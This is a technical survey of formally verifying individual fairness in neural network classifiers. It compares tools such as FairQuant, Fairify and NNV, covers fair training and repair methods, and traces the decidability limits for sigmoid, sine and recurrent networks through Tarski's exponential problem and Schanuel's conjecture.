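1. For all 30 pairs together, the computed range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.368 for men. Both ranges include the threshold 0, so the tool has to split.
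2. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 and 1.0 to 2.36. The network hires everybody here, which certifies 12 pairs, or 40%.
3. Splitting off the interview score 3 certifies another 6 pairs, or 20%.

The remaining 12 pairs have scores of 1 or 2. Hand calculation shows that 6 of them are unfair, all against the man. For example, when a = 1 and b = 3, the woman's output is 0.12 and the man's is −0.48.

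On larger problems, the tool has to stop splitting before it has decided every part. After 15 halvings it also tests random applicants in each part, and if it finds an unfair pair, it leaves that part undecided. It stops after 20 halvings even if it has found no unfair pair. The certified share is therefore a guaranteed lower bound on the share of possible applicants whom the network treats fairly. Some undecided parts contain both fair and unfair pairs, and others may be entirely fair but have ranges too wide for the tool to certify them.

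FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks it examined, so none of them is globally fair. Fairify found violations in 20 of the 32. On GC-3, the German Credit network from the opening section, FairQuant certified 58.44% of the inputs as fair in seven seconds, while Fairify certified 2.98% in eight minutes. FairQuant's certified share ranged from 19.12% to 99.80% across the networks. The highest share was for GC-5, another German Credit network, which is still not globally fair because FairQuant also found nine violations in it.

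The largest network, trained on COMPAS, had 10,000 neurons but only six input attributes. FairQuant analyzed it in 101 seconds and left nothing undecided. The 15 violations it found make up 2.40% of the possible inputs, which implies about 625 pairs to compare, few enough for a program to try them all. The results for the other six COMPAS networks imply the same number. On Adult Census, which has 13 input attributes, FairQuant certified only 24.79% of the possible inputs for a 200-neuron network after eight minutes. For this method, the number and range of the attributes can matter more than the size of the network.

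A general-purpose verifier may be enough to determine only whether a network is fair. FairQuant also reports a test of α,β-CROWN, the competition winner from the previous section, on a network made of two copies of the classifier. α,β-CROWN found violations within seconds but could not measure how common they were.

### People who cannot exist

FairQuant's percentages weight every combination of attribute values equally. German Credit has hundreds of trillions of possible combinations, while the data set describes 1,000 people. Since the input space is usually defined by a separate range for each attribute, it can include impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old who has been in the same job for thirty years.

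Inputs that match no real person do not weaken a certificate, because a network that treats every pair in the input space alike also treats the real people in it alike. They do weaken the other results, because a counterexample may describe nobody, and the share of actual applicants treated fairly could be much higher or lower than a certified share of 90%. According to the FairQuant paper, its method extends easily to a non-uniform population, but someone would have to supply a realistic distribution. Biswas and Rajan offer targeted queries, which restrict the check to a chosen part of the input space.

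Contradictory combinations of attributes are easy to exclude in principle. For example, "years in the job are at most age minus 15" is a linear constraint, so adding it to the formula keeps the problem decidable. Very unlikely combinations are harder to exclude, because there is no clear line between them and the combinations found in unusual people, whom a fairness check should protect.

### Certificates for given applicants

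NNV3 avoids most of this problem by starting from real records. It is a general verification toolbox for MATLAB, and its fairness module comes from an earlier tool by Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *FairNNV*. The module represents a set of applicants as a star set, which consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Pα ≤ q

Here c is a starting point, the vectors vᵢ are directions of movement from it, and the linear inequalities Pα ≤ q limit how far the movement can go. A layer's weighted sums map one star set exactly to another. When a ReLU can be either on or off within a set, the exact method splits the set in two.

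For each applicant, the FairNNV module flips the sensitive attribute, lets the numerical attributes vary by up to ε, and checks whether all the resulting outputs belong to the applicant's original class. According to its documentation, VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the result is "fair", "not fair" if the module finds a violation, or "unknown" if the computed output set is too large to settle the question. The Verified Fairness score is the share of tested applicants with the result "fair".

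Tumlin and colleagues report these scores for two networks trained on Adult Census. The small one has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the medium one has a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. Times are averages per applicant.

| Radius ε | Small: verified | Small: time | Medium: verified | Medium: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sensitive attribute only) | 89% | 0.78 s | 87% | 0.72 s |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 s | 86% | 2.64 s |
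| 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 s | 82% | 10.10 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 s | 71% | 21.75 s |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.41 s | 50% | 39.73 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 s | 27% | 98.70 s |

The scores count both "not fair" and "unknown" results as unverified. If the attribute has two values, the set at radius 0 contains only the applicant with that attribute flipped. An exact method should be able to check a single point, so most of the unverified 11% and 13% are probably real violations.

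At larger radii, the remainder is much harder to interpret as discrimination. An applicant close to the decision threshold fails once the permitted changes are large enough to reach it, even if the network ignores gender completely. The drop from 89% to 22% therefore reflects how many applicants are near the threshold at least as much as how the network uses the sensitive attribute. Comparing the score with an ordinary robustness check at the same radius would help separate the two effects.

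VeriVITAL also describes an apparent conflict between verification and common fairness measures. Adversarial debiasing is a training method meant to remove information about the sensitive attribute from a network's predictions. It improved measures such as disparate impact, which compares how often different groups receive the favourable decision, but the debiased networks generally had lower Verified Fairness scores than before. VeriVITAL suggests that debiasing works on the observed data but does not generalise beyond them.

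A simpler possible explanation is that the two measures concern different kinds of fairness. Suppose women in the data have lower incomes on average and a bank approves applicants above a certain income. To approve equal shares of men and women, the bank would have to lower the threshold for women, so a man and a woman with the same income could receive different decisions. This would improve disparate impact but worsen individual fairness, without any failure to generalise.

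### What the percentages count

The percentages of these tools are not comparable, because each tool counts something else.

| Tool | What the verified percentage counts | What the rest can contain |
|---|---|---|
| CertiFair | combinations of categorical attributes | combinations with at least one unfair pair |
| Fairify | parts of the input space | parts with at least one unfair pair, and parts where time ran out |
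| FairQuant | possible inputs | inputs in parts that are entirely unfair, and inputs in undecided parts |
| NNV3 | applicants in a test set | applicants with a violation, and applicants with the result "unknown" |

"Unknown" and "undecided" mean that the tool did not determine whether the network treats a pair of inputs alike or differently. The network does one or the other, and running the tool longer, splitting the inputs into smaller parts or using a more exact method may show which. Counting unknown cases as unfair would exaggerate the bias, and leaving them out of the total would hide it.

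With the first three tools, a score of 100% would prove global fairness for the definition and input space used. A lower score, such as GC-5's 99.80%, does not prove it. With NNV3, even a score of 100% would not prove global fairness, because the score covers only the tested applicants and their neighbourhoods.

### Training for fairness and repairing unfair networks

All these tools check networks that have already been trained, and most of those networks turn out to be unfair. Two recent methods are designed to produce fair networks instead.

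*Correct-By-Construction* starts with a provably fair network and tries to keep it fair throughout training. An untrained network with tiny random weights is a suitable starting point because the sensitive attribute hardly affects its output. Fairify proved six such networks fair over their whole input spaces. The proof for the Adult Census network took 38 minutes and divided the input space into 16,000 parts. That network's accuracy was 75.4%, about the same as always predicting the lower income.

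During training, the method randomises the sensitive attribute. With two possible values, each training example keeps its true value with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + 1)

and otherwise receives the other value. The number γ is chosen so that, on average, the updates to certain weights cancel out across the values of the sensitive attribute. The paper's central theorem states that if this condition holds, the network after one update is "expected to be individually fair".

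A result that holds in expectation may not hold for every trained network. For example, if a weight on the sensitive attribute starts at zero and moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, its expected value stays at zero, but after one step the weight is either 0.1 or -0.1. The proof also approximates each update as linear, which is accurate only for small steps. Larger samples make large deviations less likely but do not rule them out. The paper concludes that the trained networks are provably fair over the whole input space, but this does not follow from its proof.

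After fairness training, flipping the sensitive attribute changed no decision for anyone in the test sets, across nine combinations of data set and attribute drawn from six data sets. After ordinary training, flipping gender changed the decision for 74% of the people in a data set on law students. Fairness training reduced average accuracy by less than one percentage point and took only 2% longer on Adult Census. However, Fairify verified only the networks without fairness training. Running a whole-space verifier on the networks with it would be the natural way to settle whether they are fair.

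For comparison, the paper also reports results for networks trained with the method of Benussi and colleagues, which encloses each neuron's non-linear function between piecewise linear bounds and uses mixed-integer programming to bound the largest output difference. Between 83.50% and 99.22% of the people in the test sets received the same decision when the sensitive attribute changed. For age in German Credit, the share was 83.50%, lower than the 88.50% after ordinary training. This can happen because a change in output that stays within the bound can still change the class.

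Repair starts with a trained network. ProF, a tool by Ma and colleagues, takes 100 people from the training data and changes the network until it is provably fair to each of them and everyone similar to them.

1. It computes ranges for the last hidden layer's outputs over all the people similar to each of the 100, and adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent to make these ranges narrower. A second term in the objective preserves accuracy.
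2. It computes more precise linear bounds for the same outputs. A mixed-integer program then looks for the smallest change to the final layer that keeps each group of similar people entirely on one side of the decision threshold.

Any solution to the program proves fairness for those 100 groups, because the bounds contain every output the earlier layers can produce for them. The repair reduced the average share of the 100 people treated unfairly from 9.22% to zero. It took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. Many of the networks came from the benchmarks of two older tools, Fairify and FairQuant.

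Ma and colleagues also report an improvement of 93.16% "on the entire input space". This figure comes from 100,000 random inputs, among which the average share of unfair cases fell from 4.79% to 0.33%. In the full data sets, it fell from 10.56% to 0.43%. These figures estimate how well the repair generalises, and they show that several repaired networks are still unfair in the global sense. With gender as the sensitive attribute in Adult Census, for instance, 0.79% of the 48,842 people in the data (nearly 390) would still have received a different decision if their gender had been different.

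Random sampling can also miss violations that a directed search would find. Ma and colleagues therefore ran four testing tools that search for unfair pairs, for example near the decision threshold. On average, the tools found 5% to 16% as many violations in the repaired networks as in the originals.

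## Classifiers with sigmoid, tanh or softmax

The decidability proof for ReLU classifiers works because each neuron is linear in each of finitely many cases. Many networks instead use smooth functions built from the exponential function e^x. The two most common are the sigmoid, σ, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh:

σ(x) = e^x / (e^x + 1)

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

Nobody knows whether there is an exact verifier that works for all networks with sigmoid, tanh or softmax. The question is equivalent to a problem in logic that has been open since the 1950s. Fairness and robustness are decidable if exponentials occur in only one layer, and sound approximate methods work for any number of layers.

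### Why linear arithmetic is not enough

Linear real arithmetic can only describe shapes made of finitely many straight-edged pieces, so it cannot describe the graph of σ, which is a curve. If variables can be multiplied together, the logic can also describe curves such as circles and parabolas. Tarski proved this larger logic decidable, but it can only describe curves that satisfy polynomial equations, and e^x satisfies none.

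Verification of networks with polynomial activation functions can be expressed in Tarski's logic. *Iterated Narrow Networks* cites a result by Wurm that exact verification of these networks is ∃R-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For several activation functions related to the exponential, including the Gaussian and arctan, verification is at least this hard, and no upper bound is known.

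Whether Tarski's logic stays decidable when e^x is added to it is known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

### The equivalence with Tarski's problem

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, consider networks with rational weights and the activation functions ReLU, σ, tanh and NLReLU. NLReLU, which is rare in practice, is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). A verification query is the question of whether some real-valued input and the network's output on it satisfy a given property, written in quantifier-free linear arithmetic. Isac, Zohar and colleagues prove that an algorithm can answer all such queries if and only if the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and e^x is decidable.

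Networks are easy to translate into this theory. The equation y = σ(x), for example, becomes (e^x + 1) · y = e^x, and y = NLReLU(x) becomes e^y = ReLU(x) + 1. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore verify these networks.

The converse requires networks to express multiplication and exponentiation, although their weighted sums only multiply variables by constants. Isac and colleagues do this with logarithms:

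1. If x is at least 1, then ln x = NLReLU(x − 1). If x is between 0 and 1, then ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x). A query can obtain the inverse σ⁻¹(x) by asking for a number a with σ(a) = x. For x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to ln 0.5 = −0.693 apart from rounding.
2. For positive a and b, the product ab is the number c with ln c = ln a + ln b. Other signs reduce to this case.
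3. The exponential e^x is the number y with ln y = x.

A further obstacle is that a verification query is only about whether certain numbers exist, while Tarski's problem also includes statements with "for all". Every formula with e^x has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding it. They therefore use the function e^(1/(1+x²)), for which Macintyre and Wilkie had found such a method. Macintyre and Wilkie had also shown that deciding all statements about this function is enough to solve Tarski's problem.

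### Networks with only sigmoids

If a network uses only σ, the translation into Tarski's theory still works, but the published proof of the converse does not, because it requires NLReLU. Isac and colleagues plan to remove this requirement, and a short calculation that is not in their paper is enough to remove it.

Let b be the number with σ(b) = 2/3, so that e^b = 2. If σ(x) = t, then

σ(x + b) = 2t/(1 + t) = 2 − 2/(1 + t)

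Sigmoids and linear constraints can therefore express the reciprocal of any number between 1 and 2. Rescaling extends this to any bounded range of positive numbers that stays away from zero. Reciprocals then give squares, because 1/z − 1/(z + 1) = 1/(z² + z), and squares give products, because 2uv = (u + v)² − u² − v². Reciprocals also give e^x on bounded intervals, since e^x = 1/(1 − σ(x)) − 1.

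Bounded numbers are enough to express Macintyre and Wilkie's function, because every real number is a fraction whose numerator and denominator lie between −1 and 1, and one can multiply out the denominators. Verifying networks that use only σ is therefore also equivalent to Tarski's problem, even if every input must lie in a bounded interval.

The equivalence with σ was already known for training, the problem of deciding whether some choice of weights brings a network's error below a given threshold. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is decidable for networks of sigmoid and linear neurons exactly if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. Multiplication is easier to express in training because the weights are also unknowns.

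### Schanuel's conjecture

In 1996, Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory of the real numbers with e^x is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) uses this result to show that reachability is decidable under the same condition for sigmoid networks with any number of layers.

The difficulty is exact ties, where the score equals the decision threshold. Suppose a classifier approves applicants whose score is at least 0, and the score is σ(a) + σ(−a) − 1. This is 0 for every a, so the classifier approves everybody. A program that computes the score numerically can find that it is 0 to any number of digits, but it can never rule out a tiny negative value. In this example, a line of algebra proves that the score is exactly 0. With several layers of exponentials, it is not known whether every tie has such an algebraic explanation.

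Schanuel's conjecture implies that it does. It concerns complex numbers β₁, …, βₖ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a sum of them with rational weights is zero only if every weight is zero. It states that, among these numbers and their exponentials, some k together satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except the trivial one. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues give the example of 1 and iπ, whose exponentials are e and −1, in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*. The conjecture then implies that no such equation links e and π, a claim nobody has been able to prove.

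Karimov and colleagues also explain that Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm needs the conjecture only to guarantee that it stops. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm may run forever on some inputs, but any answer it gives is still correct. The algorithm enumerates proofs and candidate solutions, so it is not a practical verifier.

To solve Tarski's problem, it would also be enough to show how to compute the size of a certain gap around zero, which is a weaker requirement. For any system of equations with exponentials, there is a gap such that a given expression, evaluated at an isolated solution of the system, is either exactly zero or outside the gap. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti note in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* that the gap certainly exists, but that how to compute its size is an open question. Computing it is also necessary for solving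 Tarski's problem.

Tarski's question and Schanuel's conjecture were both still open in late 2026. Van Vliet's thesis, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026), describes Tarski's question as unsolved. Kojelis and Lutz say the same of Schanuel's conjecture in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (October 2026), and D'Aquino and Eterović still have to assume it for their main theorem in *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026). According to Karimov and colleagues, leading number theorists of the 1970s thought the conjecture very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and little has changed since.

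### What this means for fairness

The theory with e^x can describe two copies of a network as easily as one, so if the theory is decidable, individual fairness and global robustness are too, even with nonlinear similarity measures such as Euclidean distance.

The earlier reduction from reachability to fairness gives the converse. The classifier must be able to pass the sensitive attribute g through its layers and compute a minimum, so it needs ReLU as well as σ. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any verification query into a reachability question by adding ReLUs and one input between 0 and 1. Individual fairness is therefore decidable for networks that combine ReLU and σ if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

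This equivalence assumes that the attributes other than g are real numbers. It still holds if their ranges are bounded, by the calculation for networks with only sigmoids. If every attribute has finitely many values, a program can compute the score of every possible applicant. It fails to reach an answer only if some score exactly equals the decision threshold and the program cannot prove that they are equal.

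### One layer of exponentials

Ivanov and colleagues prove without any conjecture that reachability is decidable for certain networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids. The proof replaces each input by its exponential. For example, let v₁ = e^(x₁) and v₂ = e^(x₂). Then

σ(2x₁ − x₂) = v₁² / (v₁² + v₂)

The right-hand side contains no exponentials, so Tarski's original algorithm can handle it. If the weights are fractions with a common denominator d, the new variables are e^(x₁/d) and e^(x₂/d).

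The theorem requires each input to lie in an interval and the property to concern only the outputs. It also requires e^b to be rational for every bias b in the hidden layer, and the endpoints of the intervals must meet a similar condition. The condition on the biases rules out almost every trained network, because e^b is irrational for every nonzero rational b.

A standard argument removes this last restriction. If all the constants and interval ends are rational, the only irrational numbers that appear are powers of e^(1/k) for some whole number k. Tarski's algorithm reduces the question to whether certain polynomials with integer coefficients are positive, negative or zero at e^(1/k). Since e is transcendental, such a polynomial is zero there only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing enough digits of its value reveals its sign.

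The same method works for pairs of inputs, because two copies of the network still have only one layer of exponentials. A linear similarity condition such as x₁ ≤ x₁′ + 0.5 becomes v₁ ≤ e^0.5 · v₁′. Individual fairness and global robustness are therefore decidable for networks with one hidden layer of σ or tanh, if the similarity condition is linear. ReLU layers before or after this layer only add more cases to check.

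The method fails if exponentials are nested, as with two sigmoid layers, or if the same variable appears both inside and outside an exponent. The second case arises when a property compares inputs directly with outputs, as the original definition of individual fairness by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues does. Isac and colleagues' queries also do this, which is why they can be as hard as Tarski's problem even with one hidden layer.

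Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti describe an exception. The truth of a formula with only one exponential e^x is decidable, even if x also appears elsewhere in the formula. This covers single runs of a network with one sigmoid neuron, but not pairs of runs, because two copies of the network contain two exponentials.

### A final softmax

A softmax at the end of a classifier turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities without changing their order. If a property depends only on which class scores highest, a verifier can delete the softmax and compare the scores directly. For such properties, a ReLU network with a final softmax is no harder to verify than the same network without it.

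A confidence threshold changes this. With two classes, the winner's probability exceeds 0.9 exactly if its score leads by more than ln 9, or about 2.197. This is almost a linear condition, and a verifier can stay sound by proving the property for all leads above 2.19. With three classes, the lead no longer determines the probability. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.844, but scores of 3, 1 and 1 give it only 0.787. The condition that its probability exceeds κ is

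e^(z₂ − z₁) + e^(z₃ − z₁) < (1 − κ)/κ

Linear real arithmetic cannot express this, so exact ReLU verifiers no longer apply, and Athavale and colleagues had to approximate the softmax. The problem is still decidable for ReLU networks, because the scores are linear in the inputs within each activation pattern. The softmax is then the only layer of exponentials, and the substitution above works. If the network also has sigmoid layers before the softmax, the exponentials are nested and decidability is again open.

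### Allowing a small tolerance

A verifier can always finish if it is allowed to raise false alarms when a property holds only narrowly. Suppose it has to show that a network's output stays below 0 on a closed and bounded set of inputs. If the highest output is below 0, dividing the inputs into small enough parts and bounding the output on each will eventually prove the property. If the highest output is above 0, trying more and more rational inputs will eventually find a violation. Both searches can run forever only if the highest output is exactly 0. With a tolerance of δ > 0, the verifier may stop and report a possible violation once it knows that the highest output is above −δ, but it still certifies the property only if the property holds.

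Ivanov and colleagues note that reachability for sigmoid networks with any number of layers is decidable if all constraints are relaxed by a positive rational δ. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing the range of outputs up to a given error is NP-complete if the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the activation functions are Lipschitz-continuous (their slope is bounded). *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that verification with a tolerance is NP-complete for activation functions that are continuous, non-polynomial and computable in polynomial time, and that have a continuous, non-zero slope at some point. These include σ, tanh and GELU.

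When checking individual fairness, a verifier with a tolerance can report a possible violation even if the classifier is perfectly fair. Suppose a classifier ignores gender and approves applicants if σ(a − 3) is at least 0.5, where a is income. At a = 3, two applicants who differ only in gender both score exactly 0.5. The verifier cannot rule out that one score is just above the threshold and the other just below, so it reports a possible violation. The same happens with every fair classifier whose decision changes as income varies continuously, because both applicants' scores must cross the threshold at the same income.

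One solution is to let the decisions differ when both scores are very close to the threshold. Another is to limit the difference between the two scores instead of requiring the same decision. The classifier that ignores gender passes easily under either definition.

### Linear bounds on curves

Practical verifiers enclose σ between straight lines, as they do with ReLU. On the interval from 0 to 2, for instance, σ bends downwards. The straight line between its endpoints is therefore a lower bound, and any tangent is an upper bound:

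0.5 + 0.190x ≤ σ(x) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197x

These rounded lines are at most about 0.05 apart. The curve switches from convex to concave at 0, so on intervals that contain 0, a tangent at the wrong point would cross it. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) gives an explicit formula for the intercept that makes a line of a given slope touch the curve without crossing it. The verifier can then adjust the slopes to get the tightest bound on the output. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) instead searches automatically for good bounds for σ and tanh.

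Splitting an interval in half reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter of its size. But σ never becomes linear after splitting, as a ReLU does, so branch and bound is not complete for sigmoid networks. It can keep splitting forever if the worst case lies exactly on the threshold.

Verisig, a tool by Ivanov and colleagues, represents the sigmoid with a differential equation instead of approximating it with straight lines. If y starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate x · y · (1 − y), then after one unit of time it equals σ(x). Tools that compute the reachable states of physical systems can therefore analyze a network layer by layer, together with the machine it controls. Ivanov and colleagues verified a network that steers a quadrotor past obstacles. They also compared Verisig with a piecewise linear approximation solved by mixed-integer programming. The approximation was faster on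 small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

### Sine activations

The sine function repeats forever, so a formula can use it to define the whole numbers as the values of x for which sin(πx) = 0. With addition and multiplication, a formula can then express that a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation. The theory of the reals with addition, multiplication and sine is therefore undecidable.

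Hankala and colleagues use this to prove that training is undecidable for networks with sine and linear neurons. In their proof, the trainable weights can be any real numbers, some other weights are fixed at 1, and the network must fit its training data exactly.

Their theorem does not apply to verifying a trained network, because a network with known weights adds its inputs, multiplies them by constants and applies sine, but cannot multiply arbitrary inputs with each other. *Decidability bounds for Presburger arithmetic extended by sine* (Blanchard and Hieronymi, 2022) proves that the theory of the reals with addition, order and sine is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This theory can describe any network with ReLU and sine activations and rational weights, and can compare the network's outputs on two inputs. So if the conjecture is true and similarity is defined by linear constraints,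 individual fairness and global robustness are decidable for these networks.

Adding NLReLU makes verification undecidable, whether or not the conjecture is true. For a, b and c of at least 1, c = ab exactly when NLReLU(c − 1) = NLReLU(a − 1) + NLReLU(b − 1), and every real number is the difference of two such numbers. A verification query can therefore encode the product of any two numbers, and so encode whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. The reduction from reachability makes individual fairness undecidable too for networks that combine ReLU, NLReLU and sine.

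This requires unbounded inputs. If the inputs are bounded, each sine neuron also receives a bounded range of values. Blanchard and Hieronymi cite an extension of Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem to the exponential function combined with sine on a bounded interval, so if Schanuel's conjecture is true, verification is decidable for these networks as well.

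## Recurrent classifiers that read sequences of any length

All the classifiers so far take a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent neural network reads sequences of any length, one element at a time. The sequence could be the words of a message or the monthly records of a bank account. If the network uses ReLUs, fairness and robustness are still decidable for any one length, but they are undecidable for all lengths together.

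### One length at a time

Between elements, a recurrent network keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state. In the simple type that Bollig defines, each step computes

hₜ = f(A·hₜ₋₁ + B·aₜ + b)

where aₜ is the t-th element of the sequence and f is the activation function. The weights A and B and the constants b are the same at every step, and the initial state h₀ is part of the network. An output layer turns the hidden state into scores, and a sequence classifier uses the scores after the last element.

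For example, suppose a bank's classifier has one hidden neuron that keeps track of savings:

hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + aₜ − 0.1g)

Here aₜ is the amount an applicant saved in month t, in thousands of dollars, and g is a sensitive attribute coded as 0 or 1. The score is the final value of h. If h₀ = 0 and g = 0, monthly savings of 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give hidden states of 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

Unrolling the recurrent classifier for a fixed number of months T gives a feed-forward network made of T copies of the recurrent layer, where copy t receives aₜ and the output of copy t − 1. This is a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs, so linear real arithmetic can describe the whole network, or two copies of it. Fairness and robustness are therefore decidable for sequences of length T. They are also decidable for all lengths up to T, because an algorithm can check each length in turn.

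According to Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, unrolling was the only general method for verifying recurrent networks before theirs. Unrolling can make a small network very large. A network with 8 hidden neurons that reads ten years of monthly records unrolls into 960 neurons, and comparing two applicants requires 1,920. For sigmoid or tanh neurons, the decidability result for a single layer of exponentials covers only sequences of length one, because the second step nests one exponential inside another.

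A certificate for one length does not extend to longer sequences. In the savings example, the gap between the scores of two applicants with the same savings but different values of g can grow by 0.1 every month. If the bank allows a gap of at most 0.5, the classifier is fair for histories of up to five months and unfair for longer ones.

### A counter machine inside a network

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) that a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons can simulate any computer program. Their universal network had fewer than 100,000 neurons. They reduced this to about 1,000 in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), and to 886 in the 1995 version.

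These networks use neurons whose output is capped at 1. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, point out that a capped neuron computes ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), so ReLU networks can do the same computations.

The simulation is easiest to follow for a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold natural numbers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter that is not zero, or tests whether a counter is zero and chooses the next instruction accordingly. These machines can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can determine for each of them whether it halts.

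Siegelmann and Sontag store a counter n as 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Storing it as x = 2⁻ⁿ works equally well and makes the operations simple:

| Operation | Effect on n | Computation on x = 2⁻ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| Increment | n + 1 | x/2 |
| Decrement | n − 1 | 2x |
| Test for zero | none | ReLU(2x − 1), which is 1 if n = 0 and 0 otherwise |

The test works because x is 1 if the counter is zero and at most ½ otherwise. For example, suppose a program moves the contents of one counter to the other. The counters start at 2 and 0, so the stored values are 0.25 and 1. After the first round they are 0.5 and 0.5, and after the second they are 1 and 0.25. The test on the first counter now gives 1, and the loop ends.

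The network also has to apply the right operation at the right time. It stores a bit p for each instruction, which is 1 if that instruction is the current one and 0 otherwise. An increment should halve x only if its bit is 1, which seems to require multiplying p by x. A ReLU can do this without multiplication:

p · x = ReLU(x + p − 1)

If p = 1, the right-hand side is x. If p = 0, it is 0, because x is never more than 1. The new value of a counter is therefore

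x − ½ ReLU(x + p₊ − 1) + ReLU(x + p₋ − 1)

where p₊ is 1 if the current instruction increments this counter and p₋ is 1 if it decrements it. In the same way, ReLU((2x − 1) + p − 1) gives the result of a zero test if the test is the current instruction, and 0 if it is not. This value becomes the bit of the instruction to follow if the counter is zero, and p minus this value becomes the bit of the alternative. Everything else is weighted sums, which the weights of the next step can absorb, so a single recurrent layer carries out one machine step per input.

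The network uses each element only as a signal to take another step. If the halting instruction's bit stays at 1 once set, it is 1 at the end of a long enough sequence exactly when the machine halts. Whether some sequence produces a 1 is therefore undecidable.

Limiting the number of neurons does not make the problem decidable, although it makes reachability tractable for feed-forward ReLU networks. A universal machine has a fixed list of instructions, so the network that simulates it has a fixed number of neurons and fixed weights. Only the initial state h₀ changes between programs.

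### Other routes to undecidability

Bollig proves undecidability using Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about strings, instead of counters. An instance consists of two dictionaries that translate each letter of an alphabet into a string of 0s and 1s, and the question is whether some word has the same translation in both. For example, if the first dictionary translates A as 1 and B as 110, and the second translates A as 11 and B as 10, then both translate AB as 1110. No algorithm can answer the question for every pair of dictionaries.

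1. A number p between 0 and 1 can record a translation. Each 0 halves p, and each 1 halves it and adds ½. Starting from 0, the string 1110 gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and finally 0.4375, which in binary is 0.0111, the same string backwards. If every entry in the dictionaries begins with a 1, different translations give different numbers.
2. Bollig constructs a probabilistic automaton, a finite automaton that chooses its transitions at random, which accepts a word with probability ½(p₁ + 1 − p₂). Here p₁ and p₂ record the word's two translations. The probability is exactly ½ if the translations are the same, and differs from ½ otherwise.
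3. A recurrent network can compute this probability. Its hidden state holds the probability of being in each state of the automaton, and ReLUs select the transitions that belong to the letter it reads.

It is therefore undecidable whether a recurrent network ever outputs exactly ½. To extend this result to whether an output is at least a given threshold, Bollig replaces the acceptance probability q with q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of ¼ only at q = ½.

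The undecidability extends to state space models, an alternative to transformers for processing language. Each layer updates its hidden state by a linear formula and then applies a feed-forward network to each position separately. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, encode a two-counter machine as a model whose input sequence lists the steps of a supposed computation. The first layer adds up the increments and decrements to get the counter values, the second recovers the previous instruction to check each step, and the third counts the errors. The model accepts exactly the lists that describe an error-free computation ending in the halting state.

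This construction stores a counter as n rather than 2⁻ⁿ, which takes far fewer digits, so the problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence. If sequences have a maximum length, the problem is NP-complete when that length is written in unary, as a row of that many marks. A length written in binary takes so few digits that the unrolled model can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem. In the binary case, the problem is PSPACE-hard for models whose update weights depend on the input.

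Fairness is decidable for some recurrent networks. If every hidden neuron outputs only 0 or 1, a network with n hidden neurons has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, and two copies have at most 4ⁿ pairs of states. An algorithm can therefore decide fairness for sequences of all lengths by exploring every pair, using linear programming to determine which transitions real-valued inputs allow. Fairness is also decidable for networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits, which *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes as equivalent to finite automata.

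### Fairness and robustness for pairs of sequences

The reduction from reachability to fairness carries over to sequences. Take the network that simulates a two-counter machine, give it a sensitive attribute g in every record, and let it approve an applicant if

halt + g ≥ 2

where halt is the halting bit and g is the value in the last record. Before the machine halts, the classifier declines everybody. Once the machine has halted, the classifier approves applicants with g = 1 and declines those with g = 0. So two applicants with identical histories of the same length, apart from g, receive different decisions for some length exactly when the machine halts. Individual fairness over all lengths is therefore undecidable.

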